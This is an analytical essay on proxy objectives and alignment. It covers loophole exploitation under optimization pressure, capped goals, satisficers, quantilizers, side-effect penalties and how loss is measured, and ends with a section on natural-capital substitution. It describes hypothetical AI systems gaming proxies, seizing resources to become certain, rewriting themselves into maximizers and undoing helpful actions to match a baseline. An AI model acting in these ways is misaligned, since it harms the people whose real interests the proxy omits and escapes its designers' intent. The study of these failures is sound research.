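For example, suppose there are 1,000 policies, and an uninformed system can't tell them apart. Of these, 500 have a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 0.4, and 499 have a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. The last one exploits a loophole, with a proxy score of 3 and a true reward of 0.

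| Optimization pressure | Chance of using the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.01 |

The system mostly shifts from ordinary policies to slightly better ones at low pressure, but almost always uses the loophole at high pressure. A little pressure helps whenever the proxy and true reward are positively correlated among the policies the system starts with, so even a crude proxy can be useful.

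The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right pressure, and the gain can be very small. In this example, the best policies would give people 0.6, but a system using this proxy never gets much above 0.54 on average. Marklund and colleagues' minimum applies only to a proxy that designers fix in advance. They recommend research on systems that keep learning what people want during operation, which could reduce how much designers have to specify at the start.

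## Satiation and bliss points

Many real wants have limits, although most of the examples so far assume that people always want more of every attribute. People are satiated in an attribute when more of it adds nothing to their utility, as with oxygen for someone who can already breathe freely. A bliss point is a level beyond which more does harm, as with rainfall on a farm. Whether the excess does harm often depends on whether people can get rid of it. Too much rain harms a farm because the farmer can't remove it, whereas a household with too many blankets can leave some in the cupboard.

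Satiation and bliss points both violate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that true utility is strictly increasing. Optimization still pushes the omitted attributes to their minimum because, as Neth points out, Theorem 1 only requires the proxy to be strictly increasing. How much people lose depends on where satiation occurs.

### Enough of the omitted attribute

Suppose 10 units of a resource can go to x or y, with floors of zero, and true utility is

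U = min(x, 4) + min(y, 2),

where min(x, 4) is the smaller of x and 4. People want 4 units of x and 2 of y, and nothing beyond that. Six units of the resource give them everything they want, for a utility of 6, with 4 units to spare. A machine that maximizes x ends at (10, 0), where utility is 4. The last six units of x benefit nobody, and two of them would have been enough to provide y.

The loss here is 2 however large the budget becomes, whereas with √x + √y it grows without limit as the budget grows. The loss also stays bounded if people are satiated only in the omitted attribute. If U = √x + min(y, 2), the loss is 1.67 with 10 units and 1.90 with 100, and it never reaches 2.

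This limit depends on the floor. If y can fall to −100, and each unit lost still frees a unit for x, the machine ends with 110 units of x and a true utility of −96. Satiation can also make a harmless proxy dangerous. In the earlier example with U = x + 2y and x + y at most 5, a proxy for y did no harm because the gain from y more than made up for the loss of x. If people want no more than 2 units of y, so that U = x + 2 min(y, 2), any y beyond that adds no utility to offset the loss of x. With a floor of −100 for x, optimizing the same proxy now gives a true utility of −96 instead of 110.

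Satiation at high levels of a good also doesn't limit the loss from running out of it. If the utility from y is ln y up to 2 units and stays at ln 2 beyond that, the loss is still unlimited as y approaches zero.

### Too much of the proxy attribute

Now give both attributes a bliss point:

U = −(x − 4)² − (y − 2)².

The best state is (4, 2), with a utility of 0. The proxy is still x, so the machine increases x past the bliss point.

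| Total resources | Harm from too much x | Harm from having no y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 4 | −40 |
| 100 | 9,216 | 4 | −9,220 |
| 1,000 | 992,016 | 4 | −992,020 |

Omitting y lowers true utility by 4 in every row, and the rest of the loss comes from x, the attribute that the proxy includes. Adding y to the proxy therefore solves little. With 100 units and a proxy of x + y, the machine uses all 100, and the best split for people is (51, 49), where true utility is −4,418.

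Fixed floors limit the loss when utility always increases, but not when there is a bliss point. In this example, people get worse off as resources grow, whereas with √x + √y they only fell further behind what they could have had.

How fast utility falls depends on how harm grows with the excess. If harm grew in proportion to the excess instead of its square, utility with 100 units would be −98, and if the harm levelled off, the loss would have a limit. If people could throw away unwanted x without losing any utility, their only loss would be the 4 from having no y.

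### Capping the proxy

If people want only 4 units of x, the designer can have the machine maximize the proxy min(x, 4). Once x reaches 4, increasing it further does not raise the proxy.

Theorem 1 no longer applies, because the swap in its proof does not always raise the proxy's score. At (4, 6), taking a unit from y to make a fifth unit of x leaves the score at 4. Every feasible state with at least 4 units of x ties for the highest score, so the outcome depends on how the machine breaks ties. The table assumes that the machine starts at (1, 9) and that U = min(x, 4) + min(y, 2).

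| Choice among tied states | End state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change from the start | (4, 6) | 6 |
| At random, all equally likely | varies | 5.41 on average |
| Fewest resources in use | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Most x | (10, 0) | 4 |

The cap removes the incentive to take resources from y, but it doesn't protect y. Maintaining y takes resources, so a machine that uses as few as possible does as badly here as one that uses as many as possible. Neth suggests judging a proxy with several best states by the worst of them, and by that standard the cap doesn't help in this example.

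The cap also has to be low enough to leave resources for y. A cap of 9 leaves at most one unit for y, and a cap of 10 or more never takes effect. If utility keeps rising with x above the cap, however slightly, Theorem 1 applies in full. For example, a machine that maximizes min(x, 4) + 0.0001x ends at (10, 0). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point about AI systems with many goals in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if nearly all of a system's goals are easy to satisfy, a single insatiable one is enough for it to prefer using all the remaining resources.

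Where a cap works, it can be surprisingly loose. In the recommender example, true utility rose from 16 to 20 and then fell to 14.14. Suppose the machine shifts attention evenly and stops when the proxy reaches a cap. With a cap of 6, true utility ends at 18.8. With a cap of 14, which is 99% of the highest possible score, it ends back at 16, so the entire net loss comes from the last 1% of the proxy.

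### Never quite certain

The best-known objection to capped goals comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of his book *Superintelligence*, explains that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips will always find it more valuable to become surer that there are ten than to stop, because its confidence can always rise a little further.

Suppose a machine has made its 4 units of x but assigns a 10% chance to having miscounted, and each spare unit of resource used for checking halves that chance. With 10 units in total, it uses the remaining 6 for checks and lowers the chance of error to 0.16%. With 100 units, it uses 96 for checks, although the last unit lowers the chance of error by only about 10⁻³⁰. The expected score now rises with every unit of resource, as it did without a cap, so y falls to zero again.

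One response is to penalize the machine for using resources. If its score is the probability of success minus 0.001 for each unit it uses on checking, it stops after 6 checks, even with 100 units available. This may work less well in practice, because the penalty must cover everything the machine takes, including what it takes through other systems it builds.

Another reply is that seizing everything is a poor way to become certain, because people would resist and might defeat the agent. A commenter on an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent with modest aims might avoid trying to take over the world for this reason. This reply depends on people being able to resist. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AI systems things they may want that are easy to provide, but acknowledges that this won't keep working once they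 are vastly more powerful than humanity.

### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Its threshold applies to expected utility, so it can stop checking its work before it is certain of the result. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), an agent with a target of 9 paperclips is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made 10, because the expected number is then 9. A maximizer with a capped utility function would keep counting to become more certain.

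One of the essay's readers pointed out that moving the threshold creates a different problem. A satisficer would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly get none. The capped maximizer would refuse this gamble and make 9 instead.

Armstrong himself objects that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility, which makes becoming one an easy way to reach the threshold. Another reader gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, below her target. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she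 will hold out for 10, and her expected total is 9.

A satisficer that can already reach its target has no such need, but nothing stops it from building a maximizer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a lazy superintelligence might find it just as easy to build a harder-working one to do its job. This is the same tie-breaking problem, but with far more tied options.

### Aspiration levels

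Aspiration-based agents try to hit a target exactly, whereas a satisficer always accepts overshooting. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest version, in which the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. An agent that knows perfectly how its actions affect the world can do this whenever the number lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. At each step, it finds one action that would fall short and another that would overshoot, chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target, and adjusts the target for the next step. The target can also be a probability of success, such as 99%, in which case greater certainty does not count as an improvement.

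*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper could aim for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The paper's algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the acceptable set if that set is achievable and the model of the world is correct.

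Aiming at an average is dangerous because extremes can average out to the target. An agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial global temperature could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the ten-unit example, a machine with a target of x = 4 could choose x = 0 with 60% probability and x = 10 with 40% probability. Under the bliss-point utility function, people would then lose an average of 24 from x alone, whereas making exactly 4 units would cause no such loss. The designers therefore have the agent prefer intermediate actions.

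Many more policies meet a target than maximize a score, and the researchers want to use this freedom for safety. Designers can have the agent break ties in favor of policies that change the world less or have more predictable results. This protects y only as well as those general criteria do, because a target of x = 4 allows any amount of y from 0 to 6.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses ordinary behavior to break ties. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the design, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks those actions by expected score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, in proportion to their original probabilities.

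Picking from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If hidden harm is never negative, the expected hidden harm is therefore also at most ten times what it was under that distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

The earlier example with 1,000 policies, of which 499 are slightly better than the other 500 and one exploits a loophole, shows the effect.

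| Share of policies kept | Chance of using the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.599 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.594 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

With exponential weighting, the average never rose much above 0.54 for the same proxy. The quantilizer does better because it does not give the loophole extra weight for its extreme score.

The 499 policies with a score of 1 are tied. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that divides the probability among tied actions at the cut-off in proportion to the base distribution. The capped proxy lacked such a rule for choosing among ties. If people who make 4 units of x usually leave enough y, a quantilizer with the proxy min(x, 4) will usually leave enough too, provided that people make 4 units often enough to fill the share it keeps. It is also unlikely to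 build a maximizer or spend 96 units on checking, since people rarely do either.

Ten times a small expected loss may be tolerable, but the guarantee sets no limit if utility is logarithmic and the base distribution has any chance of leaving no y, because the base distribution's expected loss is then already infinite. According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions. A 1% chance of using the loophole in each choice becomes a 63% chance of using it at least once over 100 independent choices, compared with about 10% for the base distribution. Someone also has to supply a trustworthy base distribution.

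The same factor of ten limits the benefits, because a brilliant plan that people would almost never think of remains very unlikely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. Maier and colleagues consider a principled limit necessary. Both could be right, in which case safety would require giving up a good deal of performance.

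### Armstrong's adequate outcomes

Armstrong has also argued, more hopefully, that roughly the right values may be good enough. Suppose an AI system maximizes a mixture of how well the future satisfies people's preferences, with weight q, and how much pleasure they feel, with weight 1 − q. Armstrong expects values of q from 5% to 95% to lead to very different futures, none of them a disaster. Near q = 0, people would be happy but their choices would not matter, and near q = 1 they might get what they chose and be miserable.

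The shape of the two components determines whether the middle of the range is safe. In the next table, the machine divides 10 units between the two values, x and y, to maximize q times a function of x plus (1 − q) times a function of y. Each entry is the number of units of x that remain.

| Functions in the mixture | q = 50% | q = 5% | q = 1% | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | anything from 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
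| √x and √y | 5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0 |
| ln x and ln y | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| min(x, 4) and min(y, 2) | at least 4 | at least 4 | at least 4 | no protection |

With linear functions, the argument fails for any q other than 50%, because the machine puts everything into whichever value has the larger weight. Square roots are barely better, since a weight of 5% leaves almost no x. Logarithms give each value a share equal to its weight, so a 5% weight leaves half a unit of x, which supports Armstrong's argument if people can live on that much. If they need at least 2 units, q has to be above 20%. The argument works best when both values are satiable and there is enough for both. Only q = 0 is dangerous in that case, because any positive weight secures the full 4 units.

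A critic asked Armstrong why 5% isn't already too close to zero. In the critic's example, preferences turn out to be all that matters and a low weight halves how well the future satisfies them, which is as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything. The square-root case is worse. If true utility is √x alone, a weight of 5% loses 95% of it, though the same weight loses nothing with min(x, 4) in place of √x.

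Armstrong replied that human preferences are too poorly defined for any one q to be correct, and that people mind losing one of their values much more than they welcome gaining more of another. A smooth version of the minimum, which depends mostly on whichever value is least satisfied, might therefore describe their preferences better than a weighted sum. This is a reasonable view of people, but it assumes much of the conclusion, because a machine that maximizes a minimum never abandons either value.

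Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic proxy can pass their test however strict it is. This does not necessarily contradict Armstrong, who considers only mixtures of things that people value, a much narrower family of proxies. Cross and colleagues also call the proxy in their proof "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

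That restriction also limits how far the argument applies to omitted attributes. If people also care about a third attribute, z, which shares the budget but isn't in the mixture, the logarithmic machine divides all ten units between x and y and leaves none for z, whatever the value of q. The machine with satiable values needs only six units, so up to four could remain for z if it breaks ties in z's favor and doesn't spend the spare units on checking.

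## Measuring loss against the status quo or against the optimum

In the recommender example, optimizing a proxy for revenue and engagement quality gives a true utility of 14.14. That is 5.86 below the best feasible state and 1.86 below one of the two starting states considered earlier, but 2.14 above the other. Whether optimizing the proxy did harm therefore depends on which state we compare the result with.

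### Ideal and actual loss

Neth defines two measures of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. Actual proxy loss uses the present state instead of the best feasible one, so it is negative when maximizing the proxy increases true utility.

In the happiness and beauty example, the best feasible state is worth 6.64. A machine that maximizes happiness ends at 4.25 if beauty can't fall below zero.

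| Present state | Present utility | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss is the same in both rows because the present state affects neither the best state nor the machine's final state. The ideal loss exceeds the actual loss by the best feasible utility minus the present utility, which is 0.64 in the top row and 2.64 in the bottom row. This difference doesn't depend on the proxy, so both measures rank proxies in the same order.

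As long as the best feasible utility and the present utility stay fixed, the loss against the optimum and the loss against the status quo differ by a constant, so if one is unlimited, the other is too. This is the case when the lower bound on beauty falls. Growing resources raise the best feasible utility, so the difference is no longer constant. In the earlier example with √x + √y, the loss against the optimum grows without limit as resources grow, even though utility rises further and further above the status quo.

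When losses are finite, whether optimization was worth doing can depend on the baseline. Suppose people could find out their true utility function and maximize it instead of the proxy, losing 1 unit of utility in the process. They would end up with 5.64. If they start at (2, 2), this is better than both the 4.25 they would get from optimizing the proxy and the 4 they already have. If they start at (3, 3), it is still better than optimizing the proxy but worse than the 6 they already have.

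Neth's rule is that maximizing true utility is better than maximizing the proxy if the first option requires giving up less utility than the ideal loss. This is correct, but it compares only those two options. If people can also leave things alone, the most utility they should give up to maximize true utility is the ideal loss minus any positive actual loss. That limit is 2.40 starting from (2, 2) but only 0.64 starting from (3, 3).

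Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use both baselines without naming them. They judge most of their remedies by whether people gain relative to the initial state, and point out that this test does not measure the size of the gain. Only the procedure that keeps changing the proxy while freezing the other attributes is guaranteed to reach the optimum.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth gives a condition for each kind of loss. The condition for positive ideal loss, Minimal Balance, is that every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, optimizing the proxy leaves every omitted attribute at its floor, so the final state can't be a best state and the ideal loss must be positive.

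Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. It guarantees a positive actual loss, because the machine's final state has that attribute at its floor. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the present one and is therefore better than any feasible state with that attribute at its floor.

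In the ten-unit example, Minimal Balance holds for √x + √y and ln x + ln y. It fails for x + y and 2x + y, because (10, 0) is a best state for both. The Inada condition at zero is enough for Minimal Balance here, but the ideal loss can still be trivial, as it was with √x + 0.05√y.

Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were people dividing a fixed budget, a good agreement wouldn't leave everyone who was absent from the negotiations with nothing. The analogy is weaker than it looks because it depends on how the agreement combines people's gains. In John Nash's model of bargaining, which Neth cites, the agreement maximizes the product of everyone's gains, and that product is zero if anyone gains nothing. An agreement that maximized the sum of gains could leave some people with nothing.

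Compactness doesn't imply Minimal Balance. In one of Neth's examples, the budget is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, both floors are zero, and the proxy counts only y. Compactness holds, but x uses so much of the budget that the best state has x at its floor. Optimizing the proxy leads to the same state, so the ideal loss is zero. If the floor for x were −5, the best state would have x at about −0.26, above its floor. Minimal Balance would then hold, and the ideal loss would be 3.60.

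Unlike compactness, the two balance conditions therefore depend on the actual floors. This answers Neth's own objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't show whether real floors are low enough to allow harm.

However, assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion. If there are only two attributes and the proxy omits beauty, the best state with beauty at its floor is the machine's final state. Actual Balance then holds exactly when the actual loss is positive, so checking the condition is no easier than estimating the loss.

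With more attributes, Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. In the earlier example, 100 units of a resource are available for 20 attributes, and s units of an attribute contribute s/(1 + s) to utility. Suppose each attribute now has 2 units and the other 60 units of the resource are idle, for a total utility of 13.3. Actual Balance fails, because people could give up any one attribute, divide all 100 units among the other 19, and reach 15.97. Yet optimizing a proxy that includes only ten attributes still lowers utility to 9.09.

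To cover this case, we could assume only that the present state is better than every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors. The proof still works under this weaker condition because Theorem 1 puts them all at their floors.

### How much each condition assumes about utility

The three conditions need different amounts of information about people's utility. Neth shows this by working out which changes to the utility function leave each condition intact.

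| Condition | What it guarantees | What it needs from utility |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Unlimited loss as a floor falls | Sizes of differences between states |
| Actual Balance | Loss relative to the present | A ranking of states |
| Minimal Balance | Loss relative to the optimum | The set of best states |

The compactness condition still holds if we change the unit or zero point of utility. If we replace U with aU + b, where a is positive, the states worth at least u on the new scale are those worth at least (u − b)/a on the old one, and the condition already applies at every utility level. But it can fail under other changes that preserve the ranking, because some of them give utility a lower bound.

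Actual Balance only compares the present state with other states, so any change to the utility numbers that preserves the ranking also preserves the condition. As Neth notes, the ranking can have gaps. People don't need to be able to say whether a beautiful, poor world is better than a plain, rich one, as long as they know that both are worse than the present.

Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, so we could reorder all the others among themselves without affecting it.

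Neth takes these weaker requirements as a reason to prefer the balance conditions, and they do make the conditions easier to accept. But the conditions establish only that there is a loss, not that it is large enough to justify an expensive precaution.

### When the status quo is already bad

Neth defends Actual Balance as the idea that the world is already "somewhat well-rounded" and links it to G. K. Chesterton's parable of the fence, in which a reformer who sees no use for a fence must find out why somebody put it there before removing it. On this view, existing arrangements often protect things that nobody has thought to measure.

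This is plausible for a functioning website or university department, but much less so for a country in famine. Suppose its government maximizes calories and ignores the variety of people's diets. Even if everyone ends up eating the same porridge every day, they may be far better off than before. Bad arrangements can also last because they benefit whoever controls them, as when somebody builds a fence to keep their neighbors off common land.

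Whether the machine leaves people worse off than they are now depends on their utility function as well as on how bad the present is. Suppose people in the ten-unit example now have 1 unit of each attribute and the rest of the budget is idle. With √x + √y, their utility is 2, and a machine that maximizes x raises it to 3.16, so Actual Balance fails. With ln x + ln y, their utility is zero, and the same machine lowers it without limit. This is true even if they start with only a hundredth of a unit of each, because they still have some of an essential attribute to lose.

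Even when optimizing the proxy improves a bad situation, it may be a mistake to continue to the end. From (2, 2) in the happiness and beauty example, the machine could first use the idle part of the budget to reach (4, 2), raising utility from 4 to 6. It would then cut beauty to zero to gain another quarter unit of happiness, lowering utility to 4.25. The actual loss at the end is still negative, but stopping at (4, 2) would have given eight times the gain.

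### Loss as a share of the budget

Losses measured in utility are hard to interpret. An alternative is the share of the budget people would give up to avoid the proxy's outcome, if they could spend the rest as well as possible.

With utility √x + √y and a budget of R units, people can get a utility of at most √(2R). The machine that maximizes x spends all 10 units on x, which leaves them with √10. These are equal when R is 5, so people would give up as much as half of their 10 units to choose the allocation themselves.

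With utility ln x + ln y, the share people would give up follows from the earlier household example. Leaving a tenth of a unit of y is like spending 1% of the budget on food, which was as bad as having only 20% of the budget, so people would give up 80% of the budget to avoid this.

| True utility | y remaining | Loss in utility | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| √x + √y | 0 | 1.31 | 50% |
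| ln x + ln y | 1 | 1.02 | 40% |
| ln x + ln y | 0.1 | 3.23 | 80% |
| ln x + ln y | 0.001 | 7.82 | 98% |
| ln x + ln y | 0 | unlimited | 100% |

The share approaches 100% as y approaches zero, so a loss that is unlimited in utility is equivalent to losing at most the whole budget. The shortfall with √x + √y also looks less alarming when measured in resources, because it grows in utility as the budget grows but is always equivalent to losing half the budget.

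The measure has a long history in economics. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) sought to measure the "dead loss" from running an economy badly. His coefficient is the smallest fraction of an economy's resources that could keep everyone as satisfied as they are now. For the machine with √x + √y, it would be 0.5.

The limit of 100% depends on measuring loss by what people would give up. Lucas's *Macroeconomic Priorities* instead measures how much more people would need under the worse policy to be as well off as under the better one. If utility is √x + √y, they would need twice as much of everything they have. If it is ln x + ln y and they have a tenth of a unit of y, they would need five times as much. If they have no y, no multiple would be enough, so the loss is unlimited again.

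Lucas says there is no single right way to choose the goods used as compensation. If people with a tenth of a unit of y could receive only x, they would need 250 units of it instead of 9.9.

Lucas's calculation shows that a utility function without a lower bound doesn't have to produce large losses. With logarithmic utility, removing all fluctuations in American consumption around its trend would be worth only 0.05% of consumption. Total consumption per person typically stayed within a few percent of its trend in the years Lucas studied, so the steep part of the utility curve near zero didn't affect the result.

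### What the budget share hides

The share depends only on how people rank states, so it can be used without cardinal utility. But it is therefore the same under xy and ln x + ln y, even though the loss is finite under the first and unlimited under the second.

The difference reappears when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a machine leaves only a millionth of a unit of y, and a 99% chance that it chooses the even split. People with utility xy would give up 0.5% of the budget to avoid this risk, and people with utility ln x + ln y would give up 7%. As the remaining quantity of y shrinks towards zero, the first figure stays at 0.5% and the second approaches 100%. Deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster therefore requires cardinal utility.

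Satiation can make the share of the budget that people would give up misleadingly high. With U = min(x, 4) + min(y, 2) and a budget of 10 units, the machine that maximizes x leaves people with a utility of 4, which they could have reached with only 4 units. They would give up 6 units, or 60% of the budget, to avoid this outcome, but they had no use for 4 of those 6 units. With a budget of 100 units, the share is 96%, although the loss in utility is still 2.

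A share of 80% is what people would have paid beforehand, when they could still choose how to spend the rest of the budget. It doesn't mean that spending 80% of the budget afterward would repair the damage. A forest or a language that the machine has destroyed may be impossible to restore with any budget.

When a change affects many people, a single share can fail to show who loses. Baqaee and Burstein (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, extend Debreu's approach by asking how much of every resource an economy could discard after a change while leaving everyone as well off as before. They show that adding up each person's gains and losses in money can give a positive total even when the winners couldn't compensate the losers.

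Their measure avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on how winners can compensate losers. In their model of China's growth between 2008 and 2023, if American workers can't move between industries, the United States gains about 0.8% when the government can transfer money freely, but loses about 16% when it can use only tariffs and can't direct the revenue to those who lost. The measure can show a gain even if nobody makes the payments, so some people can still end up much worse off.

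### What would have happened anyway

Actual loss compares the outcome with the present, but the present might not have lasted. In the earlier case of separate budgets, true utility is √x + √y, where y is the condition of a building. The building goes unrepaired, and y falls from 7 to 2.4 in ten years. Over the same period, a machine raises people's supply of x from 5 units to 10.

| Comparison | Utility | Machine's result | Change |
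|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 4.88 | 4.72 | loss of 0.16 |
| Ten years without the machine | 3.80 | 4.72 | gain of 0.93 |

People are slightly worse off than they were, but the machine didn't cause the decline. Comparing the outcome with inaction is better for deciding whether to switch the machine on, while comparing it with the starting state shows whether life has got worse. Marklund and colleagues' contemporary value is close to an inaction baseline, because a system with no information usually changes little.

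These baselines have different side effects when designers build them into a machine's objective. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied penalties for changing the world. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. A machine penalized for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because once the person eats it, that can't be undone.

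Comparing with inaction removes that incentive but can create another. In a second simulation, a machine earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt to match what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the effects of each action, including delayed ones, with those of doing nothing at that moment. This comparison works well for judging a single action. To judge whether the whole project was worthwhile, people would still need to compare its outcome with what would have happened without it.

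### Ratios

Some researchers divide the best achievable utility by the achieved utility instead of subtracting. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the term "distortion" for the worst-case value of this ratio. They apply it to language models trained on comparisons from users who disagree. A distortion of 2 means users get, in the worst case, half the average utility they could have had.

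They find that even the best method has a distortion of about 2.5 when users choose fairly consistently. The worst-case distortion increases as each user's choices become more consistent, because someone who always picks the answer they prefer doesn't reveal how strongly they prefer it. Occasional inconsistency is a sign that they value the two answers about equally.

The ratio of optimal to achieved utility shows what fraction of the possible benefit people received, but only if the zero point of the utility scale is meaningful. In the happiness and beauty example, the ratio is 6.64/4.25, or 1.56. Adding 10 to every utility lowers it to 1.17 without changing any choice or either of Neth's losses. Gölz and colleagues require every utility to be between 0 and 1, so nobody can lose more than 1, but the ratio is still unlimited when the achieved utility is zero.

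The ratio also depends on which alternatives count as achievable. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares a model's result for each group of users with the best single policy for that group. In one example, half of the users want one answer and half want another, so any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 0.5. A model that can tell the users apart gives 1, which beats the "optimum" because the optimum is limited to policies that treat everyone alike. The ratio of the optimum's utility to the model's is therefore 0.5.

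## Strong and weak sustainability: is natural capital essential?

Economists have argued for decades about whether machines, buildings and knowledge can make up for the loss of forests, fish stocks and a stable climate. In effect, they disagree about whether nature is an essential attribute. Much of the argument is about production, where the effect on utility is less direct than in the earlier examples. Losing part of nature reduces what an economy can produce, which in turn reduces people's utility.

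Capital here means any stock that yields a flow of useful goods or services. Costanza and Daly (1992) apply this definition to nature. They count a population of trees or fish as natural capital because it yields new trees or fish every year. Manufactured capital includes machines and buildings, and human capital includes people's skills.

### The two positions

Under weak sustainability, each generation must pass on at least as much total capital as it received, in whatever form. Robert Solow, its best-known defender, argues in *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (1992) that people owe the future "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being". A country may therefore use up its oil if it leaves behind enough factories, technology or education to replace what the oil could have produced. In another essay, *Sustainability*, Solow points out that people who don't eat one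 species of fish can eat another. He makes exceptions for unique places such as Yosemite, but thinks it neither possible nor desirable to leave everything as we found it.

In 1977, the economist John Hartwick turned this idea into a rule that a society should invest all its rents from exhaustible resources in reproducible capital such as machines. The rent on a barrel of oil is its price minus the cost of extracting one more barrel.

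Under strong sustainability, some natural capital has no substitute, so people must maintain it separately. *A framework for the practical application* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) calls natural capital critical if it performs important environmental functions that manufactured capital can't take over. The ozone layer is a plausible example. The paper adds that people can usually rebuild a factory but can't bring back an extinct species, and that making machines requires materials and energy from nature. Even Herman Daly, a leading advocate of strong sustainability, called the more extreme position of conserving all natural capital "absurdly strong".

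Daly argues that natural and manufactured capital are mostly complements, meaning that each is useful only with the other. *What is the limiting factor?* (Resilience, 2012) gives fishing and timber as examples. The fish left in the sea, rather than the number of boats, now limit the annual catch, and standing forests, rather than the number of sawmills, limit the timber supply. More boats or sawmills would therefore add little to either.

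The economist Wilfred Beckerman criticized both weak and strong sustainability. In *How Would you Like your ‘Sustainability’, Sir?* (1995), he replied to two critics, Daly and Michael Jacobs. They accepted his case against the weak version but defended the strong one, arguing that natural and human-made capital are complements.

Daly's examples are convincing about boats and sawmills, but they don't settle whether an economy can do without fish or timber. More boats can't make up for a lack of fish, but people can eat food from farms instead. Whether a resource can be replaced also depends on the scale considered. *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018) gives the example of a coal-fired power station, which can't run on anything else without huge investment, although the electricity industry as a whole can switch to renewables. This reply to Daly is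 weaker for the climate or the ozone layer, because no industry produces a replacement for them.

### Three elasticities of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of nature rises by 1% relative to the price of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per unit of nature, the elasticity is 2.

Suppose an economy has K units of manufactured capital and N units of natural capital, with equal weights. Its output is

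- (½√K + ½√N)² if the elasticity is 2,
- √(KN) if the elasticity is 1, and
- 2KN/(K + N) if the elasticity is 0.5.

With one unit of each kind of capital, output is 1 in all three cases. The table shows how output changes when natural capital falls to a quarter of a unit.

| | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with 1 unit of manufactured capital | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
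| Output with 4 units | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Output with 100 units | 27.6 | 5.00 | 0.499 |
| Manufactured capital needed to restore output | 2.25 | 4 | no amount is enough |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output equals 2N multiplied by K/(K + N). That fraction is always below 1, so however many machines the economy builds, output stays below 2N, which is now one half. This is a mild version of Daly's limiting factor. In the extreme version, with an elasticity of zero, cutting the fish stock to a quarter would cut the catch to a quarter, and extra boats would not raise it.

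Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal's 1974 work provides the standard definition of an essential resource: output is zero without it, whatever the quantities of the other inputs. Nature is inessential in the first column, because four units of manufactured capital would restore output to 1 without any nature. It is essential in the other two, where output is zero when N is zero. But with an elasticity of 1, enough manufactured capital can make up for any loss of nature short of total loss.

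### Making a finite stock last forever

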